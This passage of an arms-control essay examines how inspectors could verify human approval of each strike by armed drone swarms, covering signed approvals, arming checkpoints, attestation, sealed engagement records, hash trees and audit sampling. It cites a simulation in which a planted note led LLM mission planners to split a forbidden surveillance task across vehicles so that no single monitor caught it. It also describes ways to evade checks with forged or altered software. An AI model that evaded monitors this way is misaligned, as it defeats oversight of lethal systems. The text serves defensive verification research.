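Mittelsteadt suggests a check that doesn't require reading any software, which is to look for chips designed to run AI programs, such as graphics processors. If the board that arms the warhead has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. He calls the method blunt and recommends it as a first pass, since ordinary processors can also run AI. They are usually slower but may be enough for a small drone, and attack swarms consist largely of small drones. The 40 drones would also have an innocent reason to carry AI chips, because they need to recognise vehicles for the operator.

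Inspectors can keep a hash of the approved code to check whether it has changed between visits. The hash has to cover the main program, the settings file and the recognition model, because a state can change how the drones behave by altering any of them. Mittelsteadt imagines a device on the weapon that periodically hashes the code and broadcasts the result. But if the drone computes the hash with its own software, an altered version can send the approved version's hash.

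A state could also give inspectors scrambled code that still runs but is hard to read. DARPA estimated at the time that the best scrambling techniques took about a day to crack.

Mittelsteadt's most unusual idea uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that processors emit when they run code. A sensor on the drone would learn the patterns of the approved software and raise an alarm if it detected an unfamiliar pattern, without revealing the code. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. Nobody had built such a sensor for treaty inspections when Mittelsteadt wrote, and he lists several things that could cause errors, including ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers.

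False alarms could be a serious problem. If a state had 2,000 drones and each drone's sensor gave one false alarm every hundred days, inspectors would receive 20 a day. The method also detects only code that is running. A hidden mode that stays switched off in peacetime emits nothing, so the sensor would not detect it until the attack the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Following an approval across the network

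In a swarm, the command to attack may arrive through another drone. Suppose inspectors open drone 17 and find that its arming circuit takes commands only from the radio. Those commands come from drone 3, which leads the group and runs planning software that the state won't let inspectors examine. Under Mittelsteadt's rule, the inspectors can't confirm human control over drone 17, because a computer on drone 3 could have generated the command.

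The state could open the relevant software on every drone to inspectors. It would disclose less if the operator's console signed each approval and each drone's checkpoint accepted only approvals with that signature. Drone 3 could then delay or lose an approval but couldn't forge or alter one, so its planning software could stay closed. Inspectors would examine the console and the checkpoints.

The table traces two commands to attack object 12, one of the 34 vehicles in the valley. The state claims that its operator approves each target.

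| Stage | Compliant path | Non-compliant path |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Drone 9 sends a picture and the position of object 12 to the console | The same |
| Human decision | The operator opens the picture and approves an attack on object 12 | The operator presses "start attack" for the whole valley |
| Signature | The console signs an approval that names object 12, its position, drone 17 and an expiry time | The console signs an order that names no object |
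| Relay | Drone 3 passes the approval on unchanged | Software on drone 3 picks object 12, writes a new command and signs it with drone 3's key |
| Checkpoint on drone 17 | Accepts only the console's signature and checks the object, the drone and the time | Accepts a signature from any member of the swarm |
| Result | The warhead arms after a person chose the target | The warhead arms after a computer chose the target |

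Every signature on the non-compliant path is genuine. The fault is in the list of keys that drone 17 accepts, so inspectors should read that list and ask where the secret keys are stored. If drone 3 had a copy of the console's key, perhaps for use when the link fails, its planner could sign approvals that looked exactly like the operator's. Inspectors can also test the path by fitting drone 17 with an inert warhead, sending it a command signed only by drone 3, and checking whether the circuit arms.

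A looser claim, that the operator approves a type of target, an area and a period, would allow software on drone 3 to pick object 12. The checkpoint would then have to enforce those limits.

Replacement drones complicate the trace from approval to attack. If drone 17 appears to have been shot down, the other drones may hold an auction that reassigns its target, object 12, to drone 22. If the approval names drone 17, drone 22 has to request a new one from the operator. An approval that names only object 12 lets drone 22 attack at once, but drone 17 may still be flying with a broken radio and attack too, because neither drone can detect that the other is using the same approval. A state that claims every engagement is approved should therefore include the drone's identity in each approval.

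Inspectors should examine the operator's console as closely as the drones. They need to establish that every approval starts with a person pressing a control and that no program can trigger it instead. They should also check that the picture on the screen shows the place whose coordinates are in the approval. Closed software on drone 9 links the picture to the coordinates, so an error or deception there could lead the operator to approve a strike on a missile launcher while drone 17 receives the coordinates of the farmhouse. Inspectors can test this link by placing known objects at surveyed positions and checking that each object's picture appears with the right coordinates.

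A fully emergent swarm may have no approval of object 12 to trace, and inspectors can reject the state's claim once they have read the rules that arm the warhead.

### Designs that make release depend on an approval

Researchers have started to build the trace into the swarm's software. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes TB-CSPN, a coordination method based on Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of steps in which each step can happen only when all its inputs are present. In the paper's example, radar, radio receivers, microphones and cameras monitor a coast. If radar and radio evidence agree within a short time, the software creates a candidate target, which a camera image can confirm as a threat. The software releases an interception mission only when it has both the confirmed threat and a human authorisation.

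In the August 2026 paper, the record of a mission links back to its justification, which would help an inspector. But the paper describes the supervisor's authority as covering the conditions for legitimate action, not every step. It includes a worked example but no measurements. It also leaves out attestation and protection against tampering, so a foreign inspector couldn't use it to confirm that a drone runs this software.

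Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues followed in November with a simulation of the design with two aerial drones and one ground vehicle (*Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, 2026). They used real autopilot software, but the vehicles, sensors and coast were simulated on one computer, and a script played the supervisor. The mission software checked that an authorisation referred to the same target as the confirmed threat and that both were still valid. An authorisation lasted 15 seconds and a confirmed threat 10, unless new camera evidence renewed it.

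The researchers tried to make the system release missions that it shouldn't. They gave it conflicting evidence, an outdated camera image or a refusal from the supervisor, 20 times each, and it released no mission in any of the 60 runs. In the runs with a refusal, it confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run without releasing a mission. But with only 20 runs of each kind, a failure rate as high as 16 per cent could have gone unnoticed.

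They also delayed the supervisor's decision. The mission went ahead every time after a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, but never after 20 seconds, because the evidence had expired. Such a time limit would suit a state that declares a maximum age for its approvals. It could also pressure the operator, who loses the target by thinking for too long.

The attacks on the system itself are more worrying. The researchers inserted a forged mission directly into the network, after the point at which the software checks for authorisation. The software accepted it in every run and sent a drone towards a building, because the network didn't authenticate messages. The drone stopped before hitting the building only because of a second layer in the design, called Guarded Swarms, which gives each vehicle an independent safety board. The board blocks commands when the vehicle gets too close to an obstacle, tilts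 too far or runs low on battery. It doesn't check whether a person authorised the mission, so an unauthorised attack that stayed within those limits would presumably have gone ahead, at least until the drone got close to its target.

In another experiment, an altered control program ignored the board's veto. The drone hit the building in all ten runs when that program was responsible for applying the veto, but stopped in all ten when a separate gate between the program and the autopilot applied it. The same should hold for Mittelsteadt's checkpoints, since one that runs inside the planning software offers no protection if somebody changes that software. Inspectors should therefore ask for a checkpoint on a separate board that checks the approval as well as the distance to the nearest wall.

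When the board's clock was frozen, sensor readings never appeared to age, so the board kept using them after the sensors had stopped. A checkpoint with a frozen clock would probably accept an approval from the previous hour for the same reason.

Borghoff and colleagues say their results apply to the logic of the safety board but not to its physical independence, because the simulated board ran on the same machine as everything else. They name a physical board as the most important next step. They also plan a console for real supervisors, whose reaction times and workload the script couldn't reproduce.

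### When each drone passes and the swarm fails

Inspectors might find no fault in any of a swarm's 40 drones and still misjudge how the swarm will behave. Suppose 34 drones are each assigned an approved target, six are spare, and the approvals specify only the targets. The drones follow a sensible rule that a spare drone takes over a target if it hears nothing for five seconds from the drone assigned to that target. If jamming then cuts communication between two halves of the swarm, each with 17 assigned drones and three spares, the spares in each half take over three of the other half's targets. The swarm makes 40 attacks with only 34 approvals, even though every drone follows its rule.

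Something similar happened in the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues. An authorisation stayed valid for several seconds, and the software issued a new mission each time the camera reconfirmed the threat. An early version treated each mission as a separate job and gave it to the nearest drone. As the intruder moved, the nearest drone changed, so both drones went after the same target and collided. Their safety boards were working, but each had only one forward-facing distance sensor, and the drones met outside its view. The researchers fixed the fault by assigning each target only once. None of this had been obvious from the written design, even with only two drones.

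Verbruggen explains why such faults are hard to predict. Messages arrive late or out of order, each vehicle has information only about what is near it, and programmers often add randomness so that the vehicles don't all do the same thing at once. The number of possible situations also grows very fast as drones are added. If each of 40 drones could only be searching, waiting, approved, attacking or returning, the swarm would have 5⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 9 × 10²⁷, which is too many to test. An error that appears once may also be difficult to reproduce.

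Simulation lets inspectors cheaply test many difficult cases, such as an approval that arrives just too late or a network that splits in half. It has little value unless it runs the state's actual software, which the state could keep on its own computers while inspectors choose the scenarios. Its results are only as good as its model of radios, weather and sensors. Test equipment can also distort results. Borghoff and colleagues at first blamed long delays on the timing of the camera evidence, but then found that their test equipment had caused them.

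Formal methods use mathematics to examine a simplified model of the swarm. In *model checking*, a program works through every situation the model allows and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Verbruggen found in 2019 that swarm engineers didn't use formal methods much. Borghoff and colleagues cite a more recent project that combined model checking with running software to stop several drones from claiming the same landing pad. A formal proof applies only to the model, so somebody still has to show that the real code matches it.

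Inspectors can check some rules one drone at a time. If each of the 40 drones never arms without a valid approval that names it, the whole swarm follows that rule, however it moves. Inspectors can't establish a group rule, such as "no target receives two attacks", by looking at one drone. The emergent behaviour Verbruggen warns about is therefore less of a problem for this part of human control than it first appears. The drones may still crowd together, fly over a village or crash, but they can't arm without approval as long as every checkpoint works. A treaty meant to make swarms checkable should put the approval rule in each drone's checkpoint instead of in the planning software.

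Field tests show the effects of conditions the simulation left out, including wind, interference and worn-out radios. But they cost a lot, tend to involve fewer vehicles than a real attack, and must follow range safety rules that exclude some of the most important cases. A recent British programme delivered a test system with eight drones, which wouldn't be enough to establish how 40 would behave. Inspectors could use simulation to find the worst situations, repeat a few of them with real drones and inert warheads, and check whether the simulation predicted what happened. If it didn't, they should trust its other results less.

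### After the inspectors leave

Altmann objects to software inspections because a state can replace the approved version once the inspectors have left. Mittelsteadt concedes the point and says that an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term. He also quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who defined effective verification as detecting a significant violation in time to respond. Secretly building missiles takes months or years, but if loading new software takes five minutes per drone, four technicians can convert the 40 drones in 50 minutes.

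A drone's owner can change its software without breaking in, and even outsiders can sometimes change it. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, describe attackers who completely overwrite a drone's built-in software, or who take apart an official update, alter it and install the result.

*Attestation* is one reply to Altmann. An inspector sends the drone a new random number. A protected chip hashes the software in the drone's memory, combines the hash with the random number and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The inspector checks that the signed result matches the approved version of the software. Because the number is new each time, the drone can't replay an old result.

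Business computers already contain chips that can attest to which software is running, but these mostly protect an honest owner against intruders. In arms control, the owner may be the one cheating, and it has the drone, a laboratory and plenty of time. It might extract the key that the chip uses to sign its reports. It could also fit two computers, one that runs the approved software and reports to the inspector, and another that flies the drone. Attestation therefore needs a physical inspection to confirm that the chip sending the reports is the one that controls the arming circuit.

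An answer at 14:00 also doesn't show what software the drone is running at 14:05. A counter in the protected chip would help if it went up by one whenever the drone loaded new software and nobody could turn it back. A crew that loaded an unapproved version for one attack and then restored the approved one would add two to the counter. At the next visit the software would match its hash, but the counter would be two higher than it should be given the state's list of updates.

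Inspectors cannot check a whole swarm this way through 40 separate exchanges, because they can reach some drones only through others. In SEDA, a protocol that N. Asokan and colleagues published in 2015, the devices form a tree. Each device checks those below it, and the combined results pass up the tree to the inspector. SEDA assumes that the connections stay the same during the check, which is unlikely for drones in flight. PADS, which Moreno Ambrosin and colleagues published in 2018, is better suited to changing networks. A protected part of each device checks that device's software at a set time, and the devices then pass the results to others they meet. The researchers tested PADS in simulation.

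A missing reply is hard to interpret. If 36 of 40 drones report the approved software and the other four report nothing, those four may have flat batteries or may be running different software. In peacetime, inspectors can ask to see them. In war, the state can say that the enemy shot them down. It is also unlikely to let foreigners query its drones during an attack, since every reply is a radio signal that could give away a position.

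### Hardware that would block an unapproved attack

A more ambitious reply is to build the restriction into a chip that the owner can't alter. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose sealing an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. They mainly discuss chips for data centres, but suggest that states might use the same technology to prove to one another that their drones require a human in the loop.

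The second processor could either report what the AI chip is doing or enforce the rule by blocking the chip unless an approval was present. If it only reported, the state could stop the reports and break its promise at any moment. Enforcement would bind the state in future as well. Aarne and Petrie call the idea "quite speculative" for military systems. They don't know how to turn a treaty obligation into a rule that a chip can check, or how other states could confirm that the chip was properly built in without learning too much about the weapon. They also don't know how to stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war breaks out. This last problem looks especially bad for small drones, because an ordinary processor may be good enough for them.

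The chips would need supervision too, since a factory could secretly make some that don't enforce the rule. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart a random sample, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state slips in *n* altered chips and inspectors sample a share *p* of all chips, the chance of catching at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 63 per cent for a thousand altered chips, but only about 4 per cent for the 40 chips of a single swarm. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of those 40, inspectors would need to sample about 7 per cent of all chips.

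States that distrust each other could require two processors, one from each side, whose outputs have to match. They would still worry, with some reason, about installing a part that can stop their own weapons from working. When researchers held the safety board's clock at zero in the Guarded Swarms simulation, the board blocked every command and the vehicle stayed on the ground in all ten runs. If a chip blocks attacks by default, an enemy who can disturb it can disarm the swarm.

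*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI computing centres as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It finds that the mechanisms most useful for treaties are also the least mature. The paper doesn't cover drones, but a rough rating of verification methods for armed swarms on the same scale might look like this.

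| Method | Most advanced public evidence | Likely rating for armed swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for AI chips | Inspectors could do it today | Currently deployable, but settles little |
| Comparing hashes at visits | Hashing is in everyday use | Currently deployable, if inspectors can read the memory themselves |
| Signed approvals with a checkpoint on each drone | Signatures are in everyday use; the checkpoint is a proposal | Near-term for new designs |
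| Attestation of one drone | Ordinary computers have suitable chips | Near-term, with doubts about a hostile owner |
| Attestation of a changing swarm | Simulation | Requires research and development |
| Monitoring of emissions | Detection of malicious software in research | Requires research and development |
| Mission release tied to a specific threat | Simulation with three vehicles | Requires research and development |
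| Chips that enforce human approval | Concept | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that, even for data centres, chips that meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of them into service. Cheap drones may enter and leave service in less time than that.

He argues that treaty hardware only needs to be tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. Like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, it should make it impossible for a state to break the protection without being found out. That seems a better aim for swarms than an unbreakable chip. Inspectors could seal each drone's arming board, record its counter reading and return at random times to check both. But a seal works only if somebody can examine it later, and a drone that flies into its target destroys its seal and counter.

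## Recording each attack and auditing the records afterwards

A drone that flies into its target destroys any seal it carried, but the control station and its record of what the operator saw and ordered survive. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed using such records to check human control, because they thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They called their proposal a "conceptual sketch", and Altmann restated it in 2024 with more detail on who holds the data and when they hand it over.

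### From the console to the treaty body

The control station records the video and other data shown to the operator, the commands the console receives, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes for the accountable operator and the accountable commander, who may be the same person. They could carry these codes in physical keys, which they would have to guard at all times. The weapon would not work without the keys.

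The engagement record is a short segment of this data that begins just before the operator selects the target. In the 2013 version, it ends with the command to attack. Altmann extends it to shortly after the command, which would also capture an immediate attempt to call off the attack. The state keeps the record in a "black box" under its own control.

A *glass box*, so called because its hardware and software are public, sits next to the black box. It stores the time of the command to attack and a hash of the engagement record, which together form a *use-of-force identifier*.

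The weapon carries a black box and a glass box too. Its glass box detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun, with its own sensor or through a signal from the weapon, and stores the time with a hash of the weapon's data. Right after the engagement, the console sends its identifier to the weapon's glass box. An auditor can later check that the console's time is earlier than the firing time, because a command given after the shot can't have caused it. If the weapon's glass box holds the console's identifier, the console and the weapon were in contact around the time of the attack.

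Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically to download the identifiers and check that the glass boxes work and are properly installed. States must register all their remotely operated weapons, so the inspectors know how many boxes to look for. Altmann also proposes a quicker method, in which control stations copy their identifiers to a national server and the treaty body downloads them over a secure channel.

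Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the treaty body asks for the original records of some attacks, chosen at random or because it has doubts about them. The state hands over the records, and the treaty body hashes them and checks the results against the hashes it already holds. The delay makes the scheme easier for armed forces to accept, because months-old video of an attack is of little use to an enemy. Altmann rejects real-time monitoring because it could hamper operations and leak information that matters in combat.

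The time stamps in the treaty body's database are readable, so anyone who broke in could count a state's engagements and see when they happened. The enemy it attacked would already know much of this, but other governments might not. Gubrud and Altmann's claim that an intruder would find only "strings of gibberish" therefore isn't quite right.

### One engagement, second by second

In an invented example, a drone that carries missiles and returns to base attacks a parked missile launcher. The hashes are also invented, and are shortened from 64 characters to eight.

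| Time | Event | What the boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:01.0 | The operator opens the picture of the launcher | Console black box: the screen and the operator's hands |
| 14:02:09.5 | The operator selects the launcher | Console black box: the selection |
| 14:02:12.0 | The operator gives the command to attack | Console glass box: the time 14:02:12.0 |
| 14:02:13.0 | The engagement record ends | Console glass box: the hash 7c1e90a4 |
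| 14:02:14.2 | The missile leaves the drone | Weapon glass box: the time 14:02:14.2 and the hash b35d08f1 of the weapon's data |
| 14:02:14.6 | The console's identifier reaches the drone | Weapon glass box: 7c1e90a4 and 14:02:12.0 |

Inspectors download the contents of both glass boxes in May, and in November the treaty body asks for the two original records. It hashes the console's record and gets 7c1e90a4, which matches the hash in the glass box, so nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it. The command came 2.2 seconds before the launch, and the video shows that the operator had the picture open for 11 seconds before giving the command. If somebody had cut two seconds from the video, the hash might have been 19f3c6d2, and the treaty body would have known that the record had changed but not what was missing.

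The order of the times doesn't prove that the drone fired because the operator approved the target. The drone could have fired on its own at 14:02:14.2, two seconds after the operator happened to approve some other target, and the times would be the same. The console's identifier reaches the drone only after the shot, so the drone didn't need it to fire.

A signed approval that names the target would help. The weapon's glass box could store the approval when it arrives and then log the shot. This would let an auditor see what the operator had approved and that the weapon had received the approval before it fired the missile. Gubrud and Altmann don't include this step, but it would fit their scheme.

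### Forty drones that don't come back

Suppose the 40 drones in the valley attack by flying into their targets. The operators have looked at 34 objects, refused four and approved attacks on the other 30. The defenders shoot down drone 17 on its way, and an operator approves drone 22 as its replacement. The consoles have now produced 31 identifiers for 30 strikes. An auditor should be able to match every strike to one approval and find only the approval for drone 17 left over.

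The four refusals produce no identifiers, because no attack followed. They would still be worth sealing, since a crew that never refuses anything may not be judging what it sees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which deals with AI agents in general, similarly advises developers to record the plans an agent rejected.

If an operator approves all 30 objects with one keystroke, the 30 strikes will share one identifier. The scheme assumes a separate decision for each engagement, so it has no built-in way to show that a 31st strike wasn't permitted. The simulated swarm described by Borghoff and colleagues had this problem by design, since one authorisation could release several missions against the same target. For the valley, an approval could list the 30 objects and give each a numbered slot assigned to one drone. A strike without a slot, or a second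 strike in the same slot, would then be easy to spot. The numbered slots are an illustration and don't come from the literature.

A state that claims only to have approved a type of target, an area and a period needs just one console record of those limits. Auditors would compare the record with the position and time of each strike.

Altmann suggests a different arrangement for weapons that destroy themselves. Immediately before the attack, the drone sends its data to the control station, which computes and stores both hashes. If each of 30 drones sent one 50-kilobyte picture, the total would be only 1.5 megabytes, which a working video link can carry within a minute. But the link is most likely to fail close to the target, where the enemy is jamming.

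The arrangement also makes the weapon's record less useful for checking the console's, because both hashes now come from the same station. A scout drone that returns to base could give inspectors a second source by keeping copies of the other drones' last messages. Altmann says the rules for weapons of this kind still have to be worked out.

If the link fails after an approval, the station has the console's record but nothing from the drone's last seconds. The gap would look the same whether the defenders shot the drone down or it abandoned the approved target and attacked something else. An auditor with only the records should mark the engagement as unknown.

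A relay makes the identifier less informative. If drone 3 passes messages on to drone 17, an identifier in drone 17's glass box shows that a message from the console arrived, but not by what route or how long it took. Drone 3 could store a hash of each approval, with the time, when it arrives and again when it leaves. If the hashes match, drone 3 passed the approval on unchanged, and the difference between the two times is the delay.

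Someone also has to keep the records of 40 drones consistent with one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. In a swarm, that is the armed force whose claim the inspectors are checking, so the inspectors would have to examine some relay records themselves.

### When the clocks disagree

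In the example engagement, the command was recorded 2.2 seconds before the launch. If each clock may be wrong by up to one second, the measured gap may be wrong by up to two, so the command still came first. A measured gap of 1.5 seconds would not be enough to show which came first. In general, the order is certain only if the measured gap is larger than the sum of the two clocks' maximum errors.

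Clocks drift apart, and one that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains about 1.7 seconds a day. Crews would therefore have to synchronise the consoles and drones before each flight and record each synchronisation. Satellite navigation signals also carry accurate time, but enemies can jam or imitate them.

Borghoff and colleagues found that a frozen clock can make old data look new, and they recommend a timer on the safety board that nobody can manipulate from outside. A weapon's glass box could also have such a timer. If it logged both the arrival of the approval and the shot on that timer, the auditor would no longer need two clocks to be synchronized.

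The records should also include the time of the camera image behind each decision. In the simulation, a confirmed threat could rest on an image about two seconds old, but the software stamped the threat with the current time and treated it as valid for a full ten seconds. An auditor who saw only the later time stamp would think the operator's information was newer than it was.

### Missing messages in simulated swarms

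Nobody appears to have published a working prototype of the glass boxes. Altmann wrote in 2024 that they still needed development and testing, which could begin in simulation, and that researchers should systematically study ways of cheating. He expected the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons, since armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks.

Routine logs may be less useful to an auditor than this suggests. Longo asks whether a swarm's makers intend its log for debugging, training, incident review or evidence. A log kept for debugging can leave out what an auditor needs. The log from the OFFSET trial, for example, didn't record which of two commanders had given an order.

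The most relevant recent work, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026), simulated a surveillance swarm of four vehicles that were forbidden to compile a complete profile of a protected site. A planted note caused the language models that planned the mission to divide the job among the vehicles. One recorded the site's coordinates, and the others covered its appearance, communications and access routes. Each vehicle stayed within its own limits, so the monitoring software detected the violation only when it combined their reports. An attack swarm could exceed a limit on its total number of engagements in much the same way.

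To detect missing evidence, the researchers numbered each vehicle's reports and ran a clock at the base that ticked once a second, even when no vehicle was reporting. If report 46 is followed by report 48, or a vehicle falls silent, the software returns "unknown" instead of concluding that nothing happened. When the researchers deleted one report or jammed one vehicle, an ordinary central monitor without these features gave three false all-clears, while the version with them gave none. In 500 randomised missions with a deleted report, the ordinary monitor wrongly reported no violation every time, an error the version with numbering and the clock never made.

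The limit on how long a vehicle can be silent before the software raises an alarm is a matter of judgement. With a limit of two seconds, the software raised about three false alarms per mission. A limit of ten seconds produced none, but the software took about nine seconds to notice real jamming. The researchers preferred five seconds, which caused a false alarm in about half of the missions.

The researchers also tested vehicles that each underreported how much data they had transmitted. The reported total was 800 bytes, below the permitted 900, but an independent radio receiver measured the true total of 1,200 bytes, which revealed the false reports. When the researchers also jammed the receiver, the result was again "unknown".

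These were controlled simulations in which the researchers knew the right answer, and Kekatos and colleagues say their figures don't measure accuracy in real operations. A bigger difficulty for arms control is that, in the main experiments, an enemy could silence vehicles but couldn't forge their identities or tamper with the monitor. The system therefore protects a commander from an enemy, but inspectors need protection from the commander, who owns the vehicles and the monitor. Serial numbers would help inspectors only if a glass box sealed each report before anyone could renumber the rest.

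When the message store filled up, one setting silently deleted the oldest reports, while another refused new ones and raised an alarm. A glass box should raise the alarm, because a state could otherwise erase an inconvenient record by generating many harmless ones.

### Sealing many records with one code

If a state deposits every identifier separately, it reveals how many attacks it made and when. It could avoid this with a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, which seals any number of records under one code. No published proposal seems to apply hash trees to drone attacks, so the following illustration borrows from their use elsewhere.

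Take four engagement records, A, B, C and D.

1. The state adds a long random number to each record and hashes the results, which gives the codes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*.
3. It hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get the top hash, and deposits only this.
4. When an auditor asks for record C, the state hands over C with its random number, along with *d* and *ab*.
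5. The auditor hashes C to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *ab* with *cd*. If the result matches the deposited top hash, C is the record the state sealed.

The auditor learns nothing about the contents of A, B and D. Larger trees need few extra codes, because each additional code doubles the number of records the tree can hold. The state hands over at most five codes to open one of 31 records, and 20 to open one of a million.

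*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies hash trees for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It also specifies a *consistency proof*, a short list of hashes which shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. A state that deposited a new top hash every day could use these proofs to show that it had only added records.

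Laurie and colleagues point out that a dishonest log operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. A treaty body could prevent this by sending each top hash to every member state on the day it arrives.

A hash tree can also help detect attacks that a state leaves out of its records. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed one that would let North Korea seal a complete list of its nuclear sites and reveal them one at a time as negotiations progressed. They divided the map of the country into 151,200 points and gave each point its own entry, even though nearly all the entries would be empty. If the other side suspected a particular place, North Korea could show whether it had declared a site there without revealing any others.

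Each registered drone could have one entry a day, recording either an attack or that it made none. A state with 2,000 drones would deposit one top hash a day and need 11 codes to open an entry. If somebody found the wreck of drone 1,417 in the valley, but the state's sealed entry for that day placed it in a depot, the state would have to explain the false record. Because the tree has 2,000 entries every day, however many attacks there are, the deposit doesn't reveal the pace of the fighting.

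Philippe and colleagues would also have the inspectors supply a random number for the state to include in what it seals. This shows that the state made the seal between receiving the number and making the deposit. With a new number and a new deposit every hour, a state would have less than an hour after each attack to invent a convincing video. If each deposit also includes the previous one, it commits the state to all its earlier deposits as well.

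Hash functions can become insecure over time. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, including one chosen by each side, so that the combined hash remains secure if at least one of them does.

A newer technique might let states avoid opening some records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove that its sealed warhead data satisfy a treaty without revealing the data. A state might similarly prove that every strike in its sealed records has an earlier recorded approval. The proof would confirm that the entries are consistent with each other, but an auditor would still have to watch some of the videos to learn what the operators saw.

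### How many records to open

An auditor can't watch every video from a long war and has to take a sample. If a share *f* of the records shows a violation, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

As in the test of operators, an auditor who checks 59 randomly chosen records has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty record if 5 per cent of them are faulty. If only 1 per cent are faulty, the auditor needs to check about 299 for the same chance.

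| Share of records with a violation | Checks for a 95 per cent chance | Checks if auditors recognise only half of the violations they open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 59 |
| 5 per cent | 59 | 119 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the total, that the list of records is complete, and that the state can't predict or influence which records the auditors choose. The middle column also assumes that auditors recognise every violation in the records they open. If a kind of violation leaves no trace in the records, auditors won't find it however many records they check.

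UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) offers a model for choosing the sample. It suggests that a state could prove some of its missile silos are empty by sealing a declaration and letting a publicly available random number generator pick which silos to show. For attack records, the treaty body could agree in advance to use a public draw on a later date. The state must seal its records before the draw, or it could find out which ones it had to show and falsify just those.

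Small sets of records need fewer checks. If five of 100 records show a violation, an auditor needs to check 45 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. But if just one of the valley's 30 strikes lacked an approval, the auditor would have to check 29 records for the same chance of finding it, so checking all 30 would make more sense.

The chance of finding a violation also depends on how the auditor spreads the checks. Suppose a state has 1,200 records from 40 swarm attacks with 30 strikes each, and it used the autonomous mode in two of those attacks, so 60 records, or 5 per cent, are bad. If the auditor draws 59 records at random from all 1,200, the chance of finding a bad one is about 95 per cent. If the auditor instead picks two attacks at random and opens all 60 of their records, the chance is only about 10 per cent. Complete attacks are easier to understand, though, because the auditor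 can match the approvals with the strikes. A sensible auditor would draw single records first and then open all the records from any attack where one looks odd.

The auditor needs to treat missing records separately. If the state can't produce eight of the 59 records, the auditor has checked only 51, and the missing eight may well be the ones the state least wants to show. Replacing them with eight others would let the state avoid scrutiny of an attack by losing its record.

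An audit sample can also contain no violations when many exist. If a state carried out 10,000 engagements and 1 per cent broke the rule, there would be 100 violations. An auditor who opened 59 records would have only a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one.

### What an intact seal leaves open

A matching hash proves that a record hasn't changed since somebody sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start.

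The picture on the operator's screen could be wrong. Borghoff and colleagues switched off the sensors in their simulation and fed the swarm forged radar, radio and camera observations of an aircraft that didn't exist. The software confirmed the threat in all ten runs of each kind, and released a mission in all ten where the supervisor authorised one. A glass box would have sealed the records of those missions without flagging an error. The best protection is a source controlled by someone else, such as another country's satellite image of the same place.

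A state could also film an operator "approving" an attack that the drones had already carried out by themselves. Short deadlines and random numbers from the inspectors limit the time available to stage such a film. The weapon's own record makes the forgery harder still, because the forgers would have to make the film and the record agree on the target, the position and the time.

Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. An operator can lend a colleague the key, and a camera pointed at the hands doesn't show a face. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, each command to a vehicle can be traced back through the mission and the sensor observations to the supervisor who authorised it. A script played the supervisor, so the trail was complete and correct even though no person had authorised the command. Auditors could compare the keys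 with duty rosters and interview some of the operators whose codes appear in the records.

A real operator may still have approved whatever the software suggested. The record shows how long each picture was open and how often the crew rejected a suggestion, and auditors can compare both with the crew's results in training. However, ten seconds of video can't show whether the operator was thinking about the target.

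The glass box may also fail to record a shot, either because the weapon has a second firing circuit that bypasses the box or because the weapon's software withholds a signal that the box relies on. A launch sensor inside the box would help, and inspectors should check the wiring when they visit. They should also confirm that the box runs its published software, perhaps by attestation. Consoles and drones are destroyed or lost in wartime, so a state will sometimes have an honest reason for missing data. Keeping a copy of every record at a second site would make such gaps less common.

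Operators may resist being filmed if they fear how the video will be used, and their government may back them. Longo asks how long a system keeps data about its operators and whether anyone could use the data to evaluate them or check their fitness for duty. The video could also become evidence in a war crimes trial. A treaty could restrict its use to checking human control, but that restriction would be hard to defend if an auditor found evidence of a crime.

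A state may refuse to open its records. Altmann expects states to hand them over to demonstrate their compliance, but a state that has broken the rule lacks that motive. The deposited hashes would still show that the records had existed, and the treaty body would have to decide how to interpret the refusal.

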